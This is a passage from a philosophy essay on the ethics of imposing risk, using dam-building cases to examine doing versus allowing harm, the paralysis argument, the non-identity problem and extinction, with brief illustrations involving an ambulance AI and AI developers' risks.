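The claim that drivers can control the risk seems weaker over a lifetime of driving, even if they are rightly confident about each trip. If something has probability p of happening on each of n independent occasions, the chance that it happens at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *The paralysis argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen 2019) cites US figures that the average motorist has three or four road accidents in a lifetime and that three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal. With p = 0.003, the chance of being in a fatal accident is 0.9% for someone who has three accidents and 1.2% for someone who has four. This is about the same as the new dam's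 chance of failing, although a crash usually kills far fewer people than the flood would. The motorist also may not be at fault, or may be the only one to die.

Steigleder treats some small risks separately because they do harm only in combination. One car's exhaust has no significant effect on anyone's health until it is combined with the exhaust from all the others. He thinks that a single driver contributes to this danger without imposing it, and that only governments can regulate it properly. This division of responsibility is sensible, but it doesn't settle how much an individual may add to the danger before any regulation exists.

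### Thresholds, exchanges and benefits

A simpler proposal is to ignore any chance of killing someone that falls below a fixed threshold, such as one in a million. A trip to the shops would then usually be permissible, but so would any number of other acts that endanger the same person. If 10,000 people each do something with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a particular villager, the chance that one of them kills him is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or just under 1%, about the same as if he lived below the new dam. After 700,000 such acts, his chance of death would be slightly over 50%, even though no single act exceeded the threshold. Applying the threshold to the villager's total risk would prevent this, but it would also forbid a person to act if doing so would push the total over the threshold, even if the act was no more dangerous than everyone else's.

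A fixed threshold also ignores how bad the harm would be. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine someone about to press a button that brings a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. They then learn that the button has the same chance of killing a million people. That is surely a reason to reconsider. But if the threshold has to fall as the number of possible deaths rises, applying it requires weighing the probability of a harm against its size, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

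Another idea is that people may impose risks on one another as long as the exchange is fair. For example, a driver who endangers other drivers accepts the same danger from them. Steigleder points out that this doesn't justify endangering pedestrians who never drive. Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a broader exchange in which people may impose different kinds of risk on each other if the totals balance, but Steigleder doubts that anyone could tell whether they do.

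Small risks can accumulate without making an exchange unfair, because everyone's exposure grows together. This is also a weakness of the proposal. Suppose each of 1,001 villagers does something that gives every other villager a 1 in 100,000 chance of death. Each then faces a total risk of about 1%. The exchange is fair, but all of them might prefer to give up the activity if the others did too. So an exchange of risks must also give people something worth having. Build involves no exchange, since the villagers do nothing that could drown the company.

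This suggests asking whether each person exposed to a risk can expect to benefit overall. Steigleder applies this kind of test to social practices that carry serious risks. For example, courts sometimes convict innocent people, but having courts protects everyone's rights better than having none. He adds that society must act as an insurer for the unlucky, because everyone gains from the practice but only some are harmed.

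This proposal handles accumulation best because it is based on the total. If traffic raises a villager's lifetime chance of an early death by one percentage point, but ambulances and food deliveries lower it by three, she gains from having roads. A stranger's trip to the cinema does nothing for her, so the test has to apply to driving in general rather than to each journey. The company in Build fails the test if the villagers get nothing from the dam. It could pass if the dam's electricity powered a hospital that reduced each villager's chance of dying by more than 1 in 100 over the same thirty years.

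MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that even a benefit to everyone always removes the objection to killing. They adapt a case from Frances Kamm in which a town considers buying an ambulance with an on-board AI. The AI will prevent the ambulance from stopping for someone in the road if running that person over is the only way to save a larger number of patients on board. Everyone in town is equally likely to be a patient or a pedestrian, so the ambulance could improve everybody's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong to use it. Their verdict is less obvious than the one against a human driver who deliberately runs over someone in his path, because a resident who opposes the ambulance is asking for a higher chance of death for himself as well as for everyone else.

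A test based only on each person's risk will also miss a difference between hazards. If a factory's fumes give each of 1,000 neighbours an independent 1 in 100 chance of a fatal disease, each neighbour faces the same risk as a villager below the new dam, and the expected number of deaths is again 10. But the chance that the fumes kill at least one person is 1 − 0.99^1,000, or more than 99.99%, while the dam will probably kill nobody. Some people will think the factory worse because it is practically certain to kill. Steigleder, who recommends special caution about catastrophes, might be more worried about the dam. Both judgements depend on something besides each person's own risk.

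### Raising a risk without risking a killing

A person can make someone else's death more likely without any risk of killing them. In *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die Without Increasing the Risk That You Will Kill Them*, Byrne imagines a gunslinger who is determined to play Russian roulette with Ben. He has four bullets and a revolver with eight chambers. Before he loads it, Annie swaps it for a revolver with six chambers. The gunslinger spins the cylinder, fires and kills Ben. Annie raised Ben's chance of death from 4 in 8 to 4 in 6, but she was never at risk of killing him, because the gunslinger would be the one to do it.

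Byrne thinks that Annie clearly wronged Ben, and he concludes that she did so by raising the risk of his death. He rejects two other explanations. The first is that Ben would have lived if she had left the revolver alone. Whether he would have lived depends on exactly how hard the gunslinger would have spun the other cylinder, and Byrne thinks there is no fact about that. The second is that Annie affected whether Ben died. A bystander who caught the gunslinger's eye just before the spin would also have affected that, without wronging anyone. Byrne leaves open whether Annie would also have wronged Ben if the gun had not fired. He can't see what would depend on the answer, since Ben would have no loss to be compensated for.

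In another case, a different gunslinger practises by loading a revolver with blanks and firing at a man. Annie has secretly replaced one blank with a live round, which kills the man. Byrne believes that Annie did kill him in this case, and would say the same if the revolver had also held fifty thousand blanks. His tentative explanation is that Annie created the risk of death by this particular means, whereas in the roulette case she only added to an existing risk.

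Build resembles the case of the live round. No reservoir threatened the second valley until the company made one, so by Byrne's reasoning the company would have killed the villagers if the dam burst, however unlikely the burst was. Bennett's treatment of chance implies that the company would not have killed them. In this case, Byrne's view is closer to what the villagers' relatives would think. In Leave, the company neither creates a risk nor adds to one.

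The distinction is harder to apply to a company that drives heavy lorries across the old dam and raises its chance of failing from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. The villagers were already at risk of a flood from that dam, which suggests that the company only increased a risk and would not have killed anyone if the dam failed. But if the lorries cracked the wall and villagers died in the flood, most people would say that the company had killed them. Byrne could reply that collapsing under a lorry is a different means of failure from crumbling with age. He admits that he can't say in general what counts as the relevant means, so this reply would need independent support. The villagers would have a complaint in any case, because raising someone's risk can wrong them even if it isn't a killing.

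### Precaution

Regulators often have to act before anyone knows how large a risk is. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, they should not wait for proof of harm before taking protective measures. Hourdequin argued that some versions of the principle rest on the distinction between doing and allowing harm. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, for example, calls for precaution when an activity threatens human health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who propose the activity. Under a rule like that, the company in Build would have to show that its dam was safe, while the company in Leave would not have to show anything, because it is not proposing an activity.

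Someone who cares only about expected deaths can't easily defend this difference in treatment, since uncertainty about an old dam is as worrying as uncertainty about a new one. Precaution also harms people, such as the patients in Huber's complaint about slow drug approval. A defender of the distinction can reply that a regulator needs less justification for the deaths it allows than a drug company needs for the deaths it causes. That could justify some delay, but not unlimited delay. A version of the principle that required precautions against every serious threat, including natural ones, would not need the distinction.

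### The paralysis argument

A rule against doing harm is far more restrictive if it covers the distant effects of ordinary behaviour. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that anyone who accepts the usual constraints on doing harm and takes these effects seriously should try to do as little as possible. They consider this conclusion absurd and treat it as a reason to doubt the constraints.

MacAskill and Mogensen first claim that almost anything a person does will have enormous unforeseeable effects. Someone who drives to the supermarket for milk slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them may conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different person is then born, who delays others in turn. Not every drive will change who is born, but each has a significant chance of doing so, which is enough for the argument. Over the centuries,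 people who exist because of the drive will cause fatal accidents, and other accidents will not happen because the people who would have caused them were never born. MacAskill and Mogensen think the deaths caused and the deaths prevented could each run into the thousands or even millions.

The driver has no reason to expect more deaths than lives saved. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the possible deaths and the possible lives saved still don't cancel out if doing harm has special weight. They compare the drive to shaking a box that contains a pair of enchanted dice. A roll below the average will save a life, and any other roll will kill someone. Whoever shakes the box receives a dollar. People who believe in constraints on killing would presumably refuse to shake it, because a chance of saving one person does not make up for a chance of killing another.

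To turn this comparison into an argument, MacAskill and Mogensen rely on three claims about moral reasons:

- The doctrine of doing and allowing is true.
- Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit, too. Otherwise Foot's rescuers could drive over the man on the road, because they would be actively saving five people by doing so.
- Reasons to benefit people oneself are no stronger than reasons to let them be benefited. Suppose you have one vial of medicine and can either save one person with it or let someone else use it to save five. You should let the five be saved, even though the one would be your own rescue.

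An invented scoring system shows how these claims combine. A death that one causes counts as −3, a death that one allows as −1, and a life saved as +1, whether one saves it or lets it be saved. Suppose that there will be 1,000 unforeseeable deaths and 1,000 unforeseeable rescues whether the driver goes out or stays at home. The total is −2,000 if she goes out, because she causes them all, and zero if she stays at home, because she merely allows them. The benefit of buying a carton of milk is too small to make up the difference. Saving a child's life wouldn't make it up either, because the child's descendants will have unforeseeable effects too. Retreating to a bomb shelter in Utah wouldn't help, because buying it, stocking it and travelling there would also have such effects.

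MacAskill and Mogensen note that Nye drew similar conclusions from chaos theory in 2014. They consider chaos theory a distraction, because non-chaotic systems can also depend sensitively on how they start, and a chaotic system can sometimes withstand small disturbances better than a linear one. They base their own argument on facts about reproduction.

They think the most promising way to keep the constraints is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future. The scoring above assumes that nothing the driver does makes good distant effects more likely than bad ones. If some actions do, their expected benefits might be large enough to outweigh the harms, but a person would then have to spend much of their life pursuing those benefits. Many people who believe in constraints would find that almost as unwelcome as sitting still, since they usually think morality leaves people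 fairly free to live as they like.

James Lenman has suggested ignoring consequences that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee, but it is hard to say what counts as foreseeable. If it means certain to follow, people could ignore any harm that isn't certain. If it means sufficiently probable, the case of the button that might kill a million people shows that no single level of probability works as the threshold for every case.

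One could also appeal to Woollard's view that a person does harm only if an unbroken chain of substantial facts leads from their behaviour to the harm. Over several centuries, some link in the chain will very probably be a mere absence rather than a substantial fact. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an illusionist's box containing millions of hidden mechanisms. The illusionist says that pressing a button on the box will result in a particular audience member's death. Whoever presses it kills that person, even though nobody can say whether any given link inside the box is a substantial fact. The comparison is limited, because anyone who presses the button knows who will die, whereas the driver has no reason to think that buying milk makes anyone's death more likely.

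Bennett's account raises a different doubt, because it implies that even sitting still can count as doing harm. If a particular future will occur only if someone stays still, Bennett would say that the person made it happen. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that a whole sequence of events can depend on someone's stillness even if no single event in it does. For any given death, most of the person's other options might also have led to it, though not to the same combination of deaths. They are not certain that their argument recommends immobility, but suspect that if it doesn't, it recommends something nearly as bad, such as living with as little planning and intention as possible.

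MacAskill and Mogensen's treatment of uncertainty may be another weak point. They assume that an agent should multiply the moral weight of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum argues that people who believe in constraints should reject this multiplication. He holds that when someone can't know that a particular act is in her power, her choice isn't just a discounted version of the choice she would face under certainty. On this view, the driver isn't committing a tiny fraction of a killing every time she goes out for milk. But the company in Build isn't committing a hundredth of 1,000 killings either, so rejecting the multiplication would also make it harder to say how strong the objection to Build is.

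### Limiting the constraint to raised risks

Unruh (2023), in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*, argues that if a person's behaviour doesn't increase anyone's ex ante risk of harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. The trip to the supermarket will lead to deaths in the distant future, but as far as anyone can tell beforehand, it is just as likely to save any given person as to kill them. Those deaths therefore get no extra weight. In the scoring example, they would count as −1 whether the driver went out or stayed at home, and both totals would be zero.

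Byrne's bystander example gives this some independent support. By catching the gunslinger's eye, the bystander may have changed which chamber was under the firing pin, and so whether Ben lived. Nobody would blame the bystander for that, because Ben's chance of dying stayed the same. The driver has the same sort of effect on people in the distant future.

The dice case is a harder test for Unruh's condition. Suppose a bad roll would kill someone who is now safe, while a good roll would save someone who is already dying. Shaking the box then raises the safe person's risk, so the constraint still applies. But if everyone is equally likely to be the one killed or the one saved, shaking the box leaves each person's chances about the same, and the condition removes the special objection to it. Those who would refuse to shake the box in both versions will find the condition too permissive. Kamm's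 ambulance case presents a similar problem, because buying the ambulance lowers everyone's risk and the condition seems to let the town buy it.

Unruh's limit also doesn't exempt small risks that people can foresee. The driver slightly increases the chance that a pedestrian on her route will die that afternoon, so the constraint applies fully to that risk. She still needs something like Steigleder's argument from control, or a benefit that the pedestrian gets from having roads, to justify the trip.

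On Unruh's view, Build remains hard to justify and needs a stronger justification than Leave, which raises nobody's risk. Without the new dam, the people in the second valley have no chance of drowning in a flood from it. Once the company fills the reservoir, each of them has a 1 in 100 chance. The company knows this in advance, so Unruh's condition does not exempt it.

The case could be different if the valley was already dangerous. Suppose that over thirty years each villager has a 2 in 100 chance of drowning in the river's natural floods, and that a dam would stop those floods but have a 1 in 100 chance of bursting. If the dam burst, the company would have drowned people who might have survived the natural floods. But building it would have halved everyone's risk, and on Unruh's view the reason against building would be no stronger than the reason against allowing the same deaths. If the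 dam instead protected 900 of the villagers and put the other 100 in greater danger, the constraint would apply again to those 100. The company would need their consent, or a reason strong enough to override their objection.

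## When the choice decides who will be born

The dams in the earlier cases could fail within thirty years. In a new case, Late Build, the company from Build puts up a dam that is certain to stand for two hundred years and then has a 1 in 100 chance of bursting and drowning 1,000 people. In Late Leave, the company refuses to repair someone else's old dam, which has the same chance of bursting at the same date and drowning the same number of people. Nobody who could drown in either flood is alive when the company decides.

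That alone doesn't excuse the company. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued that someone who leaves a man-trap on his land is to blame if it maims a five-year-old ten years later, although the child did not exist when he left it there. In a companion paper, he argued that distance in time is morally neutral in itself. But when the delay is long, the choice may also decide who the victims are.

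### Why the victims seem to have no complaint

Parfit imagined a community choosing between two energy policies. The risky one buries nuclear waste where no earthquake can happen for at least two centuries, and gives people a somewhat higher standard of living in the meantime. The community chooses it, and much later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people whose lives had been worth living. Parfit claims that these people would never have existed if the community had chosen the safe policy.

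The new dam would also change who is born. Some of the builders who came to the valley would marry there, and the dam's electricity would attract some families and allow others to stay. Even couples who would have met anyway would conceive at slightly different times, which is enough to produce different children, as in MacAskill and Mogensen's supermarket example.

These changes add up over two hundred years, or about seven generations. A villager in the seventh generation depends on 127 conceptions since the company's decision, counting her own and those of her ancestors back to the first generation (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64, if no ancestor appears twice). Even if each conception independently had a 90% chance of happening exactly as it would have without the dam, the chance that all 127 did would be 0.9^127, or less than two in a million.

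The non-identity problem is the puzzle that a choice can seem to wrong future people who would not have existed had it gone otherwise. If the new dam bursts, the argument that the company did nothing wrong has five premises:

1. If the company had not built the dam, the people who drown would never have existed.
2. Their lives were worth living, even though the flood cut them short.
3. If someone has a life worth living and would not have existed without a certain choice, that choice did not make them worse off.
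4. A choice wrongs someone only if it makes them worse off.
5. A choice is morally wrong only if it wrongs someone.

Suppose also that the dam makes nobody else worse off. It follows that building it was not wrong.

The philosopher David Boonin accepts conclusions of this kind. He thinks people resist them because a life that goes badly is usually one that somebody made worse, and they confuse the unusual case with the ordinary one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* points out that this explanation is hard to reconcile with experience, since philosophers have distinguished the two cases for decades and still think such choices wrong. Anyone who agrees with those philosophers has to reject a premise of the argument.

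Melinda Roberts rejects the third. The people who drown had only a tiny chance of existing without the dam. But when the company was deciding, their chance of existing with it was also tiny, because nobody could predict two centuries of conceptions. Suppose that a possible villager has the same tiny chance, q, of existing either way, that a full life would be worth w to her, and that drowning would reduce that value by d. Before the choice, her prospects are worth q × w without the dam and q × (w − d/100) with it, so building the dam lowers them.

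Her argument fits the practice of judging risks ex ante. However, it makes a drowned woman's complaint depend on an alternative in which she would almost certainly never have lived. It also doesn't help when the person could not have existed under the better option. For example, in another of Parfit's cases, a fourteen-year-old girl has a baby instead of waiting several years, when any child she conceived would have come from a different egg.

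### Comparing the lives of whoever exists

Person-affecting views judge a choice by its effects on particular people. Impersonal views compare how good the outcomes are, whoever lives in them, and so reject premise 5. In Late Build, a flood would cut 1,000 lives short. Without the dam, other people would have lived in their place and not drowned. On an impersonal view, that is a reason not to build the dam, even if the flood is worse for nobody. *Derek Parfit, Energy Policy and the Further Future*, a set of study notes, attributes to Parfit the view that creating worse-off people in place of better-off ones is as bad as making the same people worse off.

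The comparison is straightforward as long as the same number of people will live either way. But suppose cheap electricity from the dam lets 20,000 people live in the valley over the centuries, each with a well-being of 10, while without it 10,000 would live there, each with a well-being of 15. A flood would lower the well-being of each of its 1,000 victims by 5. Even if the flood were certain, total well-being would be 195,000 with the dam and 150,000 without it, so someone who wants the greatest total would build the dam. The same reasoning leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with very good lives.

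Comparing average well-being leads to the opposite conclusion, because the average would be 9.75 with the dam and 15 without it. But judging by the average has its own problems. For example, it could forbid a couple to have a very happy child merely because everyone else was happier still.

In *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, Parfit (2017) tried to combine the two concerns. He argued that causing someone to have a life worth living benefits them, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Under his wide dual person-affecting principle, an outcome is better in one way if it gives people more total benefit, and better in another way if it benefits each person more. Although it is called person-affecting, this principle also conflicts with premise 5, since it can count against a choice that is worse for nobody. In the example, the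 dam gives people more total benefit but benefits each person less.

Without weights for the two kinds of benefit, the company still doesn't know whether to build. Parfit hoped that the second kind would let him avoid the repugnant conclusion, but *On Parfit's Wide Dual Person-Affecting Principle* (2020) argues that even the best version of the principle can't avoid it, though accepting the principle makes the conclusion easier to justify. Parfit also left open how to compare outcomes in which some people do much worse than others, as they would if 1,000 of the valley's inhabitants drowned.

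### Wronging people without making them worse off

Another complaint about impersonal answers is that they leave the victims out. Hurley and Weinberg (2015), in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, accept that comparing outcomes can often show that a choice was wrong. But such a comparison can't show that the choice wronged the people who suffer from it, and many readers will think the drowned villagers have a grievance of their own.

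Giving them one requires rejecting premise 4. James Woodward rejected it by appealing to rights. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane crashes and kills everyone on board. The refusal violated his rights even though it saved his life. Gregory Kavka had earlier described a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not have existed without the contract, but most people think the couple did something outrageous. A defender of rights can explain this judgment by saying that everyone has a right not to be enslaved. People presumably also have a right not to be drowned by others.

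A related strategy is to change the definition of harm. Elizabeth Harman counts an act as harming someone if it causes them pain, disability or death, whether or not it leaves them worse off overall. The flood would clearly count as a harm under this definition. But so would opening a patient's chest, whether to save his life or for no reason, so another principle is needed to explain what is wrong with doing it for no reason.

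Parfit replied to Woodward that the victims would waive their rights. If a surgeon amputates an unconscious woman's arm to save her life, nobody thinks he has violated her rights, because she would have agreed. The people killed by the risky policy would regret dying young but not having been born, so Parfit thought they would consent to the choice that led to both.

Hurley and Weinberg argue that this misunderstands what consent does. They rely on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall calls second-personal reasons, which come from the claims people have on one another as equals rather than from how good the results are. A plastic surgeon who secretly improves a sleeping woman's nose wrongs her even if she likes it. Redecorating a friend's living room while he is climbing in the Himalayas violates his rights, even if the new decor suits his taste and he would have agreed to it.

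Hurley and Weinberg think that if the villagers were offered a choice between a life that ends in the flood and no life at all, their accepting the first would have little force as consent, because they would be choosing under threat. Consent might instead mean being glad afterwards. Hurley and Weinberg answer this with Parfit's own view that the teenager's child can be glad to exist and still judge, on impersonal grounds, that his mother should have waited. His gladness doesn't cancel that judgement, so it is hard to see why it should cancel a claim that she wronged him.

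This is a good reply to the argument from consent, but it doesn't fully establish the victims' claim. If the airline had sold the ticket, or the surgeon had left the nose alone, the same person would have received the respect they were owed. But the company in Late Build can avoid violating the claims of the people who drown only by acting in a way that almost certainly prevents those people from ever existing. Hurley and Weinberg could answer that someone who makes a promise he knows he will break wrongs the person he makes it to, even though there would have been no claim to violate without the promise.

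Bramble, in *The Defective Character Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, raises a related doubt. He thinks that creating a person already in a tickled state would not be tickling them, and that you can't wrong someone by creating them in a wronged state either. The comparison suits a child born with a disability better than it suits the dam, because the villagers live for years before water from the company's reservoir kills them.

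Rahul Kumar thinks the risk is enough to wrong them, whether or not the dam bursts. He works within contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that people wrong others when they break principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Kumar points out that a risk figure always applies to someone as a member of a class. A woman's chance of dying on a motorway, for example, is calculated for people who drive there, not for her with her particular parents and genes. He would say that a couple who ignore medical advice to take a drug before conceiving put their child at risk, even if the child never carried the mutation that worried the doctors.

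In the same way, the company puts at risk whoever will live below its dam. Those people will have the usual reasons to avoid drowning, and Kumar thinks they could reasonably reject a principle that allows others to endanger them for small benefits. They might be unable to regret the company's decision and still be right to blame the company for showing too little concern for lives like theirs.

But someone's particular circumstances may undercut a reason that people in general have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fertility treatment with side effects for the child. People normally have reason to avoid such effects, but if a woman could not have existed without the treatment, it is doubtful that the treatment wronged her. An earlier version of Kumar's view held that parents who skip genetic screening expose their child to an avoidable risk. Hurley and Weinberg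 similarly object that the risk was not avoidable for that child. The company's ignorance of who will drown doesn't fully explain why Kumar can set this problem aside, because the company can still know that whoever drowns would almost certainly not have existed otherwise.

### The character of the person who chooses

Bramble himself rejects premise 5. He holds that choices like Late Build are wrong if and only if they result from a morally dubious character trait, whatever they do to future people. One of his examples, taken from Boonin, is Wilma, who will have a disabled child if she conceives now. She could have a healthy child if she first took a daily pill for two months, but she can't be bothered.

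Bramble then supposes that, by some fluke, Wilma's child is born healthy. What she did still seems wrong. It seems just as wrong if a different fluke prevents her from conceiving at all, even though there is then no child she could have harmed or wronged. Her reasons are the same in all three versions, so he concludes that they explain why her act is wrong. She may be willing to harm others for trivial gains, or too self-absorbed to think about other people.

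Someone who understands the non-identity problem need not have either trait. Bramble imagines members of a rich society who are about to reject a risky policy out of concern for future people. Then one of them explains the problem, and they switch to the risky policy with relief. He finds them emotionally cold. This coldness would cut them off from some of the best things in life, and it is morally dubious because it can spread to the people around them.

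That seems an indirect reason not to drown a village. Bramble thinks that if Wilma lives alone and influences nobody, she has no reason to wait, although her choice may still be wrong. Similarly, the company's directors might have no reason not to build if they kept their coldness to themselves and nobody alive minded about the distant flood. Most people would think the company's main reason not to build is that 1,000 people could drown. Bramble's account is more convincing about whether to blame the directors than about what they should do.

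### Builders and bystanders two centuries on

Repairing the old dam would also bring workers and money into its valley, so the people who drown in Late Leave would probably not have existed if the company had made the repair. All five premises then apply to them as well.

A very small repair might not affect who is born. *Energy Policy and the Further Future* describes a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, and people die two centuries later as a result. Parfit contrasted him with the community that chooses the risky policy, because only the community's choice affects who is born. Suppose the old dam needs only one turn of a valve, which would not change who is born. The victims of its flood could then say that they would have lived longer if the company had turned the valve, while the victims of the new dam could not say this about the decision to build. Someone who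 accepted all five premises would have to conclude that the company wrongs its victims in Late Leave but not in Late Build, which reverses the usual judgement. In practice, few repairs would have so little effect on who is born.

When the repair changes who is born, impersonal answers treat the two companies alike. Each leaves a valley with 10 expected deaths that it could have prevented, and none of the total, the average or Parfit's pair of benefits depends on how the dam got there. Someone who added a separate constraint against doing harm would have to explain how the builder harms people it doesn't make worse off, and so would need to reject premise 4.

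Those who do reject it can still hold that future villagers have a special complaint against the builder. Quinn and Woollard base the constraint on a person's authority over her own body and belongings. A villager born in two hundred years will have a body of her own, and water from the new dam will invade it, whatever would have happened otherwise, whereas the villager below the old dam has at most a claim to the company's help. Hurley and Weinberg don't decide which claims people have, but they draw on the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein's idea that a negligent person makes the risk to others part of his own agency. This idea fits the builder better than it fits a company that never touched the old dam.

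Kamm's defence of the distinction is harder to apply here, because it relies on the victim losing life he would have had independently of the killer. The people below the new dam would never have existed without the company's decision. But owing one's existence to someone is different from needing their help to stay alive. A father who kills his adult daughter can't defend himself by pointing out that she would not have existed without him.

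On Kumar's approach, the villagers' reasons for not wanting to drown are equally strong in both valleys, so any difference would have to come from what the two principles require of everyone else. A ban on dangerous dams would make companies give up some profitable projects. A requirement to repair any hazard they could afford to repair might cost them far more over the years, even if one repair costs no more than giving up one project. Companies could therefore object more strongly to the second principle. This would make Late Leave easier to justify because of the burden on the company, not because of anything special about being killed.

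Bramble's account offers the least support to the builder's critics. Both companies accept a 1 in 100 chance that 1,000 strangers will drown, for the same amount of money, and they seem equally cold. Bramble could condemn the builder more severely than the other company only if being willing to create a danger were a worse trait than being willing to leave one, and the dam cases were meant to settle whether it is.

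Roberts's answer, by contrast, largely restores the dispute as it was before the delay. If possible villagers count, building raises each one's chance of drowning in the company's flood from zero to q/100, so even Unruh's narrower constraint against doing harm could apply. Late Leave also gives them worse prospects than a repair would, but only by failing to improve those prospects.

### Dangers that arrive within a lifetime

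The puzzle concerns only people whose existence depends on the choice. If the dam in the original version of Build burst after twenty years, every villager over twenty would have been alive when the company decided to build it. They could complain that the company made them worse off in the ordinary sense, and that complaint would be enough to make building wrong even if all five premises are true. David Heyd, who thinks that parents can't wrong a child by bringing it into existence, makes a similar point about a person who buries broken glass in a wood before conceiving a child. The glass may also injure a neighbour's child, who would have existed anyway.

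The non-identity problem does little to excuse an AI developer whose system might kill people in the next decade or two, because most of the possible victims are already alive. The problem would matter more if the system left people poorer or less free two centuries from now, since widespread use of AI would by then have changed who met whom and when they had children. Even for dangers that remote, Parfit didn't want the problem to make people complacent. *Climate change, non-identity and moral ontology* (2020) quotes the end of his 1983 article, where he asks whether people discussing policy should pretend that a risky choice would be against the interests of those who live much later.

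### Extinction and people who never exist

Extinction could be bad in two ways, even though it leaves no later generation to complain. The process of dying out may kill people or make them suffer, and afterwards there will be no more people. Some philosophers think that only the process matters. On their view, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst possible because it would have the most victims, but a peaceful end to humanity would not be bad at all. Others, including Parfit, count the absence of later generations as a further loss. Parfit thought that the difference between peace and a war that killed 99% of humanity was much smaller than the difference between that war and one that killed everybody.

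Parfit described a case in which humanity goes extinct without anyone being killed. People discover a way to live for a thousand years, but it leaves them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. Anyone who thinks this would be bad is basing that judgment on something other than harm to the people who made the choice.

Many people, however, accept the procreation asymmetry, which Pummer describes in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*. It holds that we are not morally required to create happy people just because they would be happy, but we are required not to create miserable ones. If the first claim is right, Parfit's last generation has no duty to have children just because later people would be happy.

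Some answers to the non-identity problem don't extend to a peaceful extinction. Those based on rights, second-personal claims or Kumar's appeal to people put at risk apply only if someone will exist who has a grievance. Impersonal views don't require this, and neither does Bramble's, since a person could be disturbingly indifferent to the end of humanity. So a philosopher can consistently hold that Late Build wrongs future people but that a peaceful extinction would wrong no one.

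Suppose an AI developer takes a 1 in 1,000 chance that its system will kill everyone within the next twenty years. More than 8 billion people are alive, so the expected number of deaths is over 8 million. One can object to this without any theory about future generations. The astronomer Carl Sagan estimated that 500 trillion more people could live if humanity survived for another 10 million years. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing them means 500 billion expected lives lost, about 60,000 times the expected deaths. Someone who weighs an unlived life like a death will judge the risk almost entirely by this second figure, which a strictly person-affecting view ignores. Nick Bostrom avoids the dispute in one of his arguments about AI by considering only people who already exist.

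The distinction between doing and allowing harm applies only to the deaths of people now alive. If the developer would be doing harm by killing them, it needs a stronger justification for that risk than a bystander needs for failing to remove it. But neither can harm people who will never exist. With respect to the lost future, causing extinction is morally different from failing to prevent it only if one choice affects the outcome more than the other.

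The two figures can also differ if AI systems outlive humanity. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants of ours with at least comparable moral status, even if they are not biological. If AI systems killed everyone and went on to have good lives, someone with an impersonal view might think that those lives made up for part or all of the lost future, but the people killed would have the same complaint whether or not those lives were good.

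## Hazards left by one's own conduct

In every version of Leave so far, somebody else built the old dam. Suppose instead that the company built it sixty years ago and later sold it to a firm that has since gone bankrupt, so the company no longer has an owner's duties. In this case, Own Dam, the chance of a flood, the death toll and the cost of the repair are the same as before. This year the company declines to pay for the repair, exactly as the company in Leave does. But if the dam bursts, the company in Own Dam will have drowned 1,000 people, as the company in Build would.

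### Letting oneself do harm

Philosophers usually discuss such hazards through smaller cases. In one, adapted from Jason Hanna's *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (2015), a woman puts poison in a teapot one morning. A man who drinks from the pot every afternoon will die today unless she warns him. In another, Ingmar Persson imagines a woman who feels a spasm starting in her finger that will pull the trigger of a gun and kill someone unless she suppresses it. Philosophers call such failures to act "letting oneself do harm". The first woman's silence would make her poisoning of the tea a killing, though the silence wouldn't itself be one.

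Hanna uses two variations, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to test how serious it is to let oneself kill someone. Someone who can save either one stranger or five should normally save the five. But if the poisoner has time either to warn the man or to save five other people from drowning, it seems she must warn him. So letting herself kill him is harder to justify than merely allowing a death.

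In the other variation, five people are about to drink the tea, and the poisoner can reach them only by driving over an innocent person who lies unconscious on a narrow mountain path. If letting oneself kill were as bad as killing, she would in effect be choosing between killing one and killing five, and she ought to drive on. But driving on seems impermissible. Letting oneself do harm therefore appears to lie between doing harm and merely allowing it.

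Together, these verdicts require a strong constraint on killing. Suppose that each death has a fixed moral weight that depends on the agent's relation to it, and that these weights add up. One death from the poisoner's own tea must then outweigh five that she merely allows, and killing one person on the path must outweigh five deaths from the tea. Killing one person therefore outweighs letting 25 die. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh (2021) runs the same tests with two people instead of five, which lowers the figure to four. Anyone who finds 25 too high can reject one of Hanna's verdicts or deny that the weights add up.

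The tests apply fairly easily to Own Dam. If the company can afford to repair either its own old dam, with 10 expected deaths, or a stranger's dam, with 50, the verdict about the drowning strangers suggests that it should repair its own. But if repairing its own dam would require blasting a hillside and killing the one man who lives there, the verdict about the mountain path suggests that it must leave the dam alone.

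One difference is that the tea is certain to kill, while the dam will probably stand. Unruh considers a poisoner who can't remember whether she put arsenic or sugar in the pot. She can either pour the tea away or save five strangers who have definitely swallowed arsenic. Unruh thinks the poisoner may go back for the tea even if she is only 75% sure that she poisoned it. It is much less obvious that she may do so if the chance is only 1%. The company faces that same 1% chance, but with 1,000 lives at stake.

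### Why should it matter that the hazard is one's own?

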